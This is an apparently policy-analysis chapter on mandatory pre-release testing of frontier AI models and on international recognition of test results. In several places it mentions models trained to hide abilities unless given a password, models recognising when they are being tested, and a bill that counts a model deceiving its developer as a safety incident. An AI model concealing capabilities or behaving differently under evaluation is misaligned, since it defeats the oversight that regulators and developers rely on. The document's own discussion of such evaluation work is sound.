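A developer that breaks a voluntary promise to test its models usually faces no penalty. Legislators can change this gradually by requiring developers first to publish what testing they do, then to let auditors check it, and finally to get approval before each release.

### From promise to permission

Suppose Heron's maker announces that it will test every new model for hacking ability. If it later skips a test, nobody can force it to run the test. The promise still has some legal weight, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive customers, and investors can sue a listed company that misleads them. A company can largely avoid both risks by keeping its promise vague or withdrawing it before breaking it.

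A disclosure duty requires a company to publish its testing policy and results, and the state can fine the company for lying or publishing nothing. The company can still run poor tests if it describes them truthfully.

A compulsory audit gives an outsider the right to see the company's records, so the state no longer has to rely on the company's own account. But a bad audit result doesn't by itself stop the company from releasing its next system.

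Requiring approval before release shifts the burden of proof from the government to the company, which can't legally release a model until it shows that the model is safe enough and gets permission. Under the weaker rules, a model is legal until the government shows a reason to restrict it.

The law also has to settle what happens if the regulator doesn't respond to an application in time. Under a 1938 American law, a company could sell a new drug after 60 days unless the regulator objected. Since 1962, the company has had to wait for approval. The older rule suits companies that want to release products quickly, but it lets products through whenever the regulator has too few staff to review them in time.

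### How company frameworks became state law

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first framework setting out which dangerous abilities a developer would test for and what it would do if it found them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed, and at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul other companies promised to write their own. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish one.

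A developer covered by SB 53 must publish a safety framework and follow it. It must publish a report with each new frontier model and send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

Under California's SB 53, each company still chooses its own danger thresholds. Some developers have weakened their pledges to pause, and the law would have allowed this as long as they published the new version and a justification within 30 days. An earlier draft of the bill would have required annual outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement.

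New York's RAISE Act went through a similar change. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after agreeing on amendments that dropped the ban and brought it close to California's law. Developers will have 72 hours to report incidents, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These duties start on January 1, 2027.

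Illinois went further by requiring annual outside audits. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the Illinois law with those of California and New York because all three cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. Some California lawmakers now want independent safety auditors stationed inside the leading AI companies, according to PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026).

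The three state laws made it harder for companies to quietly abandon a promise, but none requires a developer to pass a test set by someone else.

### What Washington asked for in 2026

In the first week of June, President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to submit frontier models for a 30-day review. In Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, both members of Congress, called the order an important step but said many people were asking whether the law could keep up. In August the White House finished its testing framework, which has a 30-day window and classified tests, but did not publish it.

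On September 29, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed an accord with four voluntary steps. These include setting up "robust internal controls", having an independent outside auditor assess them, and forming a board committee to read the auditors' reports, according to Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding". According to its text, it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. The companies were already doing some of these things or had promised to, Associated Press noted.

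The accord gave no dates, but the White House published some on December 3, after the companies met its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. By December 31, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee.

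Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could sign a contract on December 31, give the auditor very little to do, and still keep its word.

The order, the framework, the accord and the December deadlines are all voluntary, and a company that ignored them would face no fine. But the government has other powers, and in June it used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's models. A developer might reasonably think that refusing a voluntary review is risky, but it wouldn't know how much cooperation is enough.

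### What the FRONTIER Act would require

Obernolte and Trahan's first draft, in June, would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In July, Obernolte introduced a successor, the FRONTIER Act, with five original cosponsors, including Trahan (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

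The July bill took some of its wording from state laws. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by the privacy think tank FPF, found that the state laws counted a model's deception of its developer as a safety incident but the June draft did not. The July text counts such deception as an incident.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers. The duties are cumulative, so the largest developers have all of them.

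| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new model, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Also had revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework, register, pay for a yearly audit, and report on the risks of internal use, normally every three months |
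| Very large | Also had revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years | Hire a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

Heron would be exempt because training it took only 6 × 10²⁵ operations. If its maker trained a bigger model, the maker would soon count as large, since it spends $400 million a year. It would then need an auditor but not a verifier.

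A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise these thresholds but not lower them. That is a serious flaw, because only Congress could extend the law to dangerous models trained with less computing power.

An auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with its own framework. If the framework requires only one easy hacking test a year, a developer that runs the test passes the audit. A verifier, which the bill calls an independent verification organisation, also judges whether the framework is good enough, and can recommend a harder test.

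The verifier judges whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. By this standard, a model expected to bring $100 billion in benefits would pass even with a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion in damage, because the expected loss is only $50 billion. The developer and its customers would get most of the benefits, while everyone would share the risk. Nobody can estimate the benefits or the risk well, so two honest verifiers could easily disagree.

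Under the bill, each organisation that wants a licence as a verifier has to propose its own benchmarks and methods, and the Under Secretary decides whether they are adequate. Developers would then hire and pay the verifier themselves, which creates the conflict of interest discussed earlier. A standards body could supply one set of tests for all the verifiers, so that developers would gain less by shopping around for a lenient one.

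A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could then suspend the model's release, development or internal use. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. The Secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing.

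The penalty for most violations would be up to $1 million a day, or $365 million over a year. That yearly maximum is about 22% of annual revenue for a company that only just counts as very large, but 0.7% for one with revenue of $50 billion. Disobeying an emergency order could cost $10 million a day.

The July text would also have taken some power away from the government. No federal official could have restricted a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk except through the text's emergency orders, so officials could no longer have used export-control law to freeze a model overnight on those grounds. Developers would have gained a procedure and a right to a hearing, which they lacked in June.

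The bill would also have taken effect slowly. If Congress had passed it on January 1, 2027, the licensing rules would have been due by the end of June. If the first verifier had got its licence that September, the largest developers would have had until September 2028 to hire one. The first report could have arrived as late as March 2029.

### The revised bill and its rivals

Trahan has since revised the bill. The new version still relies on licensed verifiers and lets the government block dangerous models, but it doesn't override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues report that the bill sets no binding federal safety standards, and that Obernolte has not formally joined it, though he and Trahan are still talking.

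Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act also leave stronger state laws in place. Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of their SAFE AI Act in November, and the draft text followed on December 2, according to Targeted News Service. "No industry gets to police itself," Jacobs said in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

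| Measure | Who checks the developer | Power over a release | Other features | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Licensed private verifiers | The government can block a dangerous model | No binding federal safety standards | Bill without a Republican sponsor |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | No release without approval | A licensing system for advanced models | Bill from one Democratic senator |
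| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the company | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block them | Covers internal use, and makes developers liable for some of their models' unintended actions | Bipartisan discussion draft |
| Illinois law | Outside auditors, every year | No approval needed | First law of its kind | Enacted |
| California's auditor bill | Independent auditors inside the company | Not its main purpose | Would add to SB 53, which has no compulsory audit | Proposed |

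The MONITOR Act comes closest to the compulsory stage of Hassabis's plan, because a developer would need permission each time. The SAFE AI Act is the strictest overall. It would let CAISI, the government's testing centre, require companies to set limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep a specified amount of human oversight. In effect, the centre could forbid fully automated AI research.

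Most of the SAFE AI Act would not apply for 18 months, though the emergency powers would start almost immediately. Hacking tests have become too easy for the best models in much less than 18 months, so the dangers could change more than once before most of the Act applies.

None of these bills is close to becoming law. In mid-September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

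### The European route

The European Union created legal duties first and worked out the details afterwards. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document them, give information to companies that build on them, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training uses more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, must also evaluate the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

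The Act doesn't specify which evaluations to run. Those details are in the Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Independent experts drafted it with developers and other groups. Signing the code is voluntary. A company that signs can show that it complies with the law by following the code, while one that refuses has to show this in some other way and can expect more questions. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

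The code tells signatories to use independent outside evaluators for models with systemic risk, but it has two exceptions. A developer may skip outside evaluation if the model is about as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it looked for qualified evaluators early and found none, for example after a public call lasting 20 working days. A developer that wants to avoid outside evaluation might use the second exception by offering terms too poor to attract evaluators. The AI Office, which enforces these rules, should therefore ask to see the terms and the list of applicants.

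In Europe, a developer sends the AI Office a report on a model's risks around the time of launch, but generally doesn't need approval before releasing the model. The Commission can still demand documents, test the model itself, and order the developer to restrict or withdraw it.

The Commission has been able to impose fines for breaches of these duties only since August 2, 2026. The fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, the maximum is $1.5 billion, far more than a year of daily fines under the FRONTIER Act. Models already on the market in August 2025 do not have to comply until August 2027.

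The European arrangement suits a test that changes every quarter. Congress could require developers to test adequately for a short list of catastrophic risks and accept the standards body's current protocol as one way to comply. A developer could use a different method if it convinced the supervising agency that the method was at least as strict.

### Acting now or waiting

The best reason to wait before making testing mandatory is that the tests aren't good enough to decide whether a company may sell its product. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, says that researchers can learn a lot by attacking a model, but "still can’t say when we’ve tested enough to call a system safe". If 20 safe frontier models come up for review each year and the test wrongly fails 5% of them, the government will block about one safe model a year.

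Mandatory testing may also make developers less open. At present, a lab can show evaluators an unfinished model and ask for help with a fault. If the same evaluators could stop the launch, the lab's lawyers might want to read every message before it is sent.

Supporters of strong rules also have reason to be careful. A weak law can be worse than none, partly because Congress seldom returns quickly to a subject it thinks it has dealt with. In October Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, could make it legally harder than it is now to prevent a dangerous release, and might forestall stronger rules later.

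One argument against waiting to require testing is that companies, when left to choose, have mostly kept the promises that demanded little of them. In a September letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group ARI (2026) and allies including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen cited that summer's incidents with AI agents and called for binding government standards and compulsory, independent audits. The incidents did happen, but the letter is weak evidence of how common the problem is, because the signatories want these laws anyway.

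Restraint will probably get harder for AI developers. OpenAI's proposal for federal rules, reproduced with comments in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), predicts that competition between companies and countries will intensify as AI speeds up its own development. A lab that can spare 30 days for a review this year may feel unable to do so next year.

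The immaturity of the tests is also a weaker reason to wait than it seems. The Washington Examiner article argues for licensing verifiers now because the tests are immature, and steady demand would attract money and talent to the science of testing. A 2025 Senate bill took a similar approach. It would have had the Department of Energy run a testing programme and kept advanced systems out of interstate commerce until they met its criteria, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). One purpose stated in the U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) was to give Congress the data it needed for later rules.

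Requiring developers to take a test is different from requiring them to pass it, though both sides of the debate often treat the two as one requirement. A law that makes developers submit their models does little harm if the test is inaccurate, since the main drawback is a delay of up to 30 days. It also produces the results that researchers need to improve the test. A law that makes developers pass can block a safe model or give false confidence in a dangerous one, so it needs much better evidence that the test is accurate. Congress should make submission compulsory soon and require a pass only after the tests have proved accurate.

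### When passing should become compulsory

Hassabis would make passing the tests compulsory once the protocol is "effective and robust", and Bengio wants a precise road map. The table suggests checkable conditions for meeting Hassabis's standard. The numbers are suggestions, and a legislature might reasonably choose stricter ones.

| Condition | How to check it | Suggested mark |
|---|---|---|
| Results are repeatable | Two laboratories test the same 50 models without seeing each other's results | They agree on at least 80% of the models that either one flags |
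| The test rarely misses a danger | Evaluators test models in which researchers have hidden a known ability | None missed out of 60 |
| False alarms are rare | Evaluators test models that researchers know to lack the ability | At most one false alarm out of 60 |
| Appeals work | An independent panel hears practice cases, some with faulty questions planted in them | It decides within 15 days and finds nearly all the faults |
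| Reviews finish on time | The body publishes the dates of every voluntary review | 95% finish within 30 days for two quarters |

Repeatability needs a careful definition because most models will be safe, and even poor laboratories can agree on those. Suppose two laboratories test the same 50 models and each flags 5 as dangerous, but only 3 of the flagged models are the same. The laboratories agree on 46 of the 50 models, or 92%, but they agree on only 3 of the 7 that matter, those that at least one of them flagged.

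Statisticians often correct for this with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (A − C)/(1 − C)

where A is the share of cases on which the two agree and C is the share on which they would agree by chance. Each laboratory clears 90% of the models and flags 10%, so C is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82. Kappa is then (0.92 − 0.82)/0.18, or about 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. That would be too low for a test that can keep a product off the market.

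To measure how often a test misses a dangerous ability, the standards body needs models whose abilities it already knows. Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues showed in 2024 that researchers can train a model to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. The standards body could give such models to its evaluators without the password and count how many hidden abilities they find. If the evaluators missed none in 60 models, the 3/n rule would put the miss rate below 5% with 95% confidence. One false alarm in 60 models without hidden abilities would put the false-alarm rate below about 8% at the same confidence level.

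Most of these models would have to be small, because training 60 frontier models for practice would cost too much. An ability that researchers have hidden may also be easier or harder to find than one a model conceals by itself. The body should therefore include a few large models and treat the measured rates as rough estimates.

Some tests will meet the conditions long before others. Hacking tests could qualify first because their results are clear, while tests for deception may take years because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Passing should therefore become compulsory one risk at a time, but developers should submit their models for all the tests from the start.

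The law could make testing mandatory on a fixed date or once the tests meet set conditions. A fixed date lets developers and auditors plan, and nobody can delay the requirement by disputing the quality of the tests. But the date may arrive before the tests are ready. In 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as hiring software, partly because the technical standards were late.

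Waiting to require the test until the conditions are met avoids forcing companies to pass a bad test, but it also gives them a reason to keep the test bad. Developers that fund the standards body and sit on its board could cut its budget, object to each new method, or submit too few models for anyone to measure the test's error rates.

In a 1984 law on hazardous waste, the US Congress gave the Environmental Protection Agency a series of deadlines to write treatment standards. If the agency missed the last one, in May 1990, burying the remaining untreated waste would automatically become illegal. Companies that had reason to delay the standards now needed them. The agency issued the final set that month.

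An AI law could similarly make passing the hacking test compulsory 12 months after enactment and the biology test after 24, provided the tests met the published conditions. If a test wasn't ready by its date, each developer would need the supervising agency's individual approval to release a frontier model. Most companies would prefer a known test to an official's judgement, so they would want the standards body to succeed.

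That fallback gives the agency a lot of discretion, which a President could use to reward friendly companies. The law should make the agency decide within 30 days, publish its reasons and defend them in court if the developer sues. The fallback should expire as soon as the test meets the conditions.

Neither the labs nor the standards body should decide whether the conditions are met, because both have a stake in the answer. The July FRONTIER Act would have required the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, to report every year on the market for verifiers. The GAO could also check the error rates and publish its findings. The Supreme Court doesn't let an arm of Congress carry out the law, so the supervising agency would have to make the formal decision. It would also have to explain any disagreement with the GAO.

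## Can a test result in one country count in another?

Developers often release a model in dozens of countries on the same day. If 12 of those countries each required its own 30-day review, one after another, the reviews would take almost a year. Running them at once would be quicker, but the world's few hundred specialists would have to do much the same tests 12 times. Under a mutual recognition agreement, one country accepts test results or certificates issued in another, which could save most of that work.

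### What countries could share

Countries could share vocabulary, test methods, results or legal decisions, and each of these takes more trust than the one before.

Governments can agree on definitions without giving up any power, but agreeing is harder than it looks. ISO, the international standards organisation, defines risk in its management standards as the effect of uncertainty, whether good or bad. The European Union's AI Act defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity. A developer that bought insurance could say it had reduced its risk in ISO's sense without making anyone outside the company safer.

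Two institutes can share a method only if they agree on every detail of the procedure, and they have to agree again whenever the test changes. Each has its own software and its own idea of a fair test.

Sharing results also requires trust in the people who produced them. If Japan accepted a Canadian result, it would have to trust that the Canadian evaluators had followed the method, stayed independent of the developer and tested the version sold in Japan. Japan would want to see the evidence, some of which might be secret.

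A country that accepts another's legal decision also accepts the other's view of how much danger is tolerable. Suppose two countries agree that a model has a 3% chance of being dangerous. If one delays any model above 1% and the other delays only models above 5%, they will reach opposite decisions from the same result, even though neither has made a mistake.

Since 2019, American and European drug regulators have generally relied on each other's inspections of medicine factories, but each still decides for itself which medicines to approve. AI regulators could realistically aim for the same arrangement.

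### How a laboratory's result crosses a border

In 2000, 36 accreditation bodies from 28 economies signed the mutual recognition arrangement of the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC), and many others have joined since. Suppose a South Korean laboratory measures the lead in a toy that a company wants to sell in Germany. Years before the test, assessors from other countries visit the Korean accreditation body, read its files and watch it inspect a laboratory. If they are satisfied, the body joins the arrangement, and assessors return about every four years.

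The Korean body then accredits the toy laboratory against ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for test laboratories. From then on, Germany's accreditation body treats the laboratory's reports as equal to those from laboratories it accredited itself.

The laboratory still has to test the toy against the European limit for lead, because the arrangement covers the laboratory's competence, not the rules a product must meet. The arrangement also binds only the accreditation bodies, so a German regulator has to accept the report only if a law or treaty requires it.

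A similar arrangement for AI would let an American laboratory run a European test without Europe adopting American pass marks. A visiting assessor can tell whether a laboratory is measuring lead correctly because chemists agree on how to do it, but most AI tests have no agreed method. Recognition would therefore have to begin with the few AI tests that already suit accreditation, such as attacks on a simulated network.

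### The limit in the Common Criteria agreement

Security certificates are a closer comparison, because the evaluator has to judge what an attacker could do. The Common Criteria are an international security standard for products such as firewalls and smart cards. The maker writes down its security claims, a licensed laboratory checks them, and a national authority reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate that other member countries accept. CCUF's *Who recognizes CC certificates?* lists 28 members, including the United States, Germany, India and Japan, but not China.

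Common Criteria certificates have seven levels of assurance. At level 1 the laboratory mostly checks that the product works as described, while at level 7 the maker must supply a mathematical proof about the design. Under the original agreement, members recognised each other's certificates up to level 4. A new agreement in 2014 cut this to level 2 for most products, according to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, a guide from Germany's security agency, BSI.

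The exception is a product that follows a collaborative protection profile, a detailed set of requirements and tests that members have written together for one type of product. According to Common Criteria's *Certified Products*, recognition can then reach level 4. Without a profile, a certificate at level 3 or above counts abroad only as a lower one, so a company that paid for a level 4 evaluation in one country might get credit for level 2 in another.

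Higher levels depend more on the evaluator's judgement, so members had less reason to expect a foreign laboratory to reach the same conclusion. Some European countries kept a separate arrangement among themselves that covers higher levels.

AI regulators could similarly accept limited audits (AAL-1) from many countries, but more thorough ones (AAL-3) only from close allies. The history also suggests that a detailed shared protocol for each kind of test would make countries more likely to recognize each other's results than a general promise of trust would. But protection profiles take a long time to write, so a shared AI protocol should fix only the procedure and leave the tasks to be set in each new edition.

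### What the government institutes have tried together

Government testing institutes already work together in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), which began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The United Kingdom became coordinator when the network changed its name, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*.

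Members don't have to accept each other's results. They have published three joint tests, mainly to find out why results differ.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) began with a pilot in which the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same downloadable model, Llama 3.1 405B. On GSM8K, a school arithmetic test, Singapore first got 89.9% and the United States 96.4%, though they had given the model the same worked examples. The institutes compared their code and found that they had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning and extracted its final answers differently. After they corrected for these differences, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. Britain's was 94.8%.

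On a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, the same model scored 73.3 in Britain, 77.5 in Singapore and 82.7 in the United States. With a pass mark of 80, it would have passed in one country and failed in two. The scores differed because of deliberate choices. The American institute had told the model to reason step by step and had spent extra time improving the instructions. Sharing code can reveal a mistake like the one in the arithmetic test, but institutes also have to agree in advance on how much effort to put into getting a good score from the model.

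Singapore led the second exercise, which tested the safeguards of two downloadable models in ten languages. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report that people judged 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable on average and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, but on privacy they were weaker in English. The automatic grader disagreed with people on 18.9% of answers in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu. It often accepted answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help.

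Canada's graders found that some questions didn't make sense under Canadian law. One was a request to copy T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which was meant to test whether the model would help someone break copyright. Eliot's copyright lasts until the end of 2035 in Britain, but it expired in Canada in 2016. So a request for help with a crime in one country can be harmless in another, even if it is translated perfectly.

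The third exercise, in 2025, tested agents. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the part on fraud and leaks of private information, in which two models attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages. One model passed about 33% to 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the other passed 14% to 35%. These pass rates make the agents look more dangerous than they were, because failing to complete a harmless task also counted as failing the test. Each model was tested only once in each language, so small differences mean little. The two automatic graders disagreed with people on 15% to 41% of tasks and were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

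In the hacking part, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office varied the settings for two other models. The choice of benchmark affected success the most. Rewording the instructions or removing a tool had no significant effect, and tokens beyond the first million helped little. The finding about tokens is already out of date, since the stronger models that AISI tested later did much better with far larger budgets. If the network had made 2.5 million tokens a permanent standard in 2025, every member would now be underestimating the best models in the same way, and their agreement would wrongly suggest that the results were accurate.

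The United States helped lead the pilot, but the reports on the two later exercises don't list it as a participant. This matters because most of the leading developers are American.

Joint testing hasn't given every member the ability to run tests alone either, and a country without that ability can't check the results it is asked to accept. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) examined who did what in all three exercises. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the agent test, but Singapore ran them, and no published record shows Kenya or Canada running a model in any exercise. The records can't show whether the two countries chose this role.

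In July 2026 the network met in Seoul and completed its first guide to good practice, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guide, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), sensibly separates scoring from prompting. Evaluators should score all answers the same way, but may prompt each model differently to measure its best performance. The guide covers only existing tests that a computer can mark. It leaves out agents, attacks on safeguards, trials with human novices, a model's tendencies and the interpretation of results, which make up most of what a frontier standards body would have to do. The network plans to work on agents next.

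### Formal standards

ISO and the IEC run a joint committee on AI that includes the United States and China. It published a vocabulary in 2022, the management standard ISO/IEC 42001 in 2023 and an overview of AI testing in 2025. That year it was still drafting more specific documents, including one on red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults. These standards help countries describe tests in the same terms, but they don't set the score at which a model counts as dangerous on a hacking test.

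European harmonised standards have more legal force, because a company that follows one is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the law. In 2023 the European Commission asked the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to write them for the AI Act by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. The first draft, on quality management, went out for public comment only in October 2025, and the organisations shortened their procedures to try to finish the main standards by the end of 2026. The Commission has proposed delaying some of the rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 and others until August 2028.

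Europe couldn't simply adopt ISO/IEC 42001, partly because it addresses risks to an organisation's goals, while the AI Act protects people's health, safety and rights. The Act's harmonised standards cover high-risk uses such as hiring, not the hacking ability of a general-purpose model, so even when finished they won't help the AI Office decide whether to accept an American test result for a frontier model.

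### China's tests and its proposed organisation

Since August 2023, China has required companies to complete a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. A 2024 technical document, which became the basis of a national standard the next year, lists 31 risks and requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. A model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set of harmless ones. Other countries could copy the 5% limit, which stops a developer from passing by making its model refuse almost everything.

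Most of the 31 risks concern content, including political subversion, discrimination and violations of privacy. A Chinese approval is therefore of little use in judging whether a model can take over a company's network, and an American one wouldn't show that a model met China's political rules. A separate Chinese framework, updated in September 2025, covers loss of control and help with weapons, but it sets out principles without pass marks.

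China belongs to neither the institutes' network nor the Common Criteria agreement. But its accreditation body belongs to the ILAC arrangement, and foreign buyers rely on Chinese laboratories to test many ordinary goods. China and the United States could start by agreeing on how to measure one ability in a downloadable model that both can run. Neither would have to reveal a secret model or accept the other's censorship or export rules.

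In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly based in Shanghai. The proposal emphasises developing countries' access to AI as well as common rules. The emphasis on access could appeal to governments whose institutes have contributed questions to joint tests but had no computers to run them on. But the world could end up with two sets of standards if China's organisation and an American body each signed up their own partners.

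### What governments said in autumn 2026

On September 21, a group of leaders called for compulsory testing before release, common standards, and a possible international institution that would set standards, verify compliance, and convene governments when models crossed capability thresholds. The first version of the statement has signatures from 20 countries and the European Commission (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). By the next day, 21 countries had signed (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). The United States and China did not sign (The Hague Insider, *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI*, 2026).

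Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries, including France, Britain and Japan, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, as signatories of the Paris Call of November 9. Google is not on the list, although the head of its AI laboratory proposed the American standards body. The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and say they will publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format. They also recognise that the institutes' network can help make results comparable.

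The declaration's most useful promise is the standard format, because regulators can't compare results that leave out the token limit or the number of attempts. The declaration sets no deadline for the format. It also proposes a public repository that could include benchmarking tools. Test questions still in use should be kept out of the repository.

Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight and credible ways to evaluate powerful systems (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He suggested starting with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries need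 common methods to evaluate and verify risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

None of these statements requires a country to accept a foreign test result. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway signed both the first version of the September call and the Paris Call, so they would be natural members of a small trial of mutual recognition, but together they have few frontier developers to test.

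### An American body or a joint one

Hassabis wants to start with an American body and hopes that other countries will build on its standards. The United States can act faster alone, has legal power over most of the leading developers, and could give its evaluators classified information about weapons. But other countries would have little say in the tests, and the US government could weaken the body or stop it from publishing.

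In 2023 Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues proposed an international consortium for AI risk evaluations. Developers and independent evaluators would belong to it, and it would coordinate who tests what and how developers respond to dangerous results. This could reduce duplicated work and bring in evaluators from more countries. But nobody has founded it, and its members would have to agree on funding, secrecy and voting before it tested anything. Developers would also help run the organisation that evaluates them. Adan and colleagues found in the joint tests that belonging to an international project doesn't by itself give a country control over the testing.

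Computer security took the slower route of writing national rules first and shared ones later. The United States published its own criteria in 1983, and several European countries and Canada later wrote theirs. Together they produced the first version of the Common Criteria in 1996, and five countries agreed to recognise each other's certificates in 1998. If AI took the same 15 years, starting in 2026, countries would reach a similar agreement in 2041.

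It would be better to begin with an American body, since waiting for a treaty would leave models untested, but foreign institutes should take part from the start. The body should publish its procedures and use the Paris signatories' reporting format once that format exists. It should also let partner institutes watch tests and repeat some of them on their own computers. Partners should help write the procedures before the body adopts them, because countries will find it much harder to change once they have built different systems.

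### What recognition can't cover

Some tests have to stay secret. A test of whether a model can help build a nuclear weapon may contain classified facts, and the American government can't send it to nine other institutes. It could tell close allies how the model did, but they would have to take the result largely on trust. The original Common Criteria agreement let members refuse a certificate when a product would protect classified information, and an AI agreement would need a similar exception. Evaluators also have to hold back some unclassified material. UK AISI reports that Canada's institute recommends openness about aims and methods but would withhold sensitive biological and hacking datasets.

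Military models would mostly stay outside any agreement. The EU's AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes, and armed forces test their own under separate guidance. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) extracted 240 testing practices from 26 such documents, mostly American, British and NATO. An army is unlikely to show a rival how well its models work. A civilian certificate also wouldn't cover a military version of the same model, which might have different training, tools and safeguards.

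Downloadable models cross borders regardless of what a regulator decides. If Europe banned one, companies there might stop offering it, but anyone who already had the weights could keep using them. These models are also the easiest for countries to test together, because every institute can download the same file. Mutual recognition therefore works best, technically, for the models that regulators can control least. It is still useful for these models, because a shared warning could help governments and companies repair their defences at the same time.

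### A model tested in America and sold in Europe

Suppose the American standards body has fully reviewed Heron, the start-up's model from earlier, and the company now wants to offer it in the EU. Heron took 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, so EU law presumes it poses systemic risk. The AI Office could divide the American evidence as follows.

| American evidence | What Europe could do | Reason |
|---|---|---|
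| 300 failed attempts to take over a simulated network | Reuse, after checking the set-up | The result doesn't depend on where the user lives |
| Biology trial with human novices | Reuse the full report | A repeat would be slow and expensive |
| Classified weapons test | Ask for a summary, or run a separate test | The questions can't leave the United States |
| Refusals of harmful requests in English | Repeat in other European languages | Safeguards and automatic graders vary by language |
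| Audit of how the company protects the weights | Reuse, but inspect any European data centre | A copy stored in Europe may have different protection |
| No test of harmful manipulation | Run a new test | The European code covers this risk |
| No report on copyright or training data | Require new documents | These are European legal duties |
| American permission to release | Make a separate decision | Europe may tolerate less risk |

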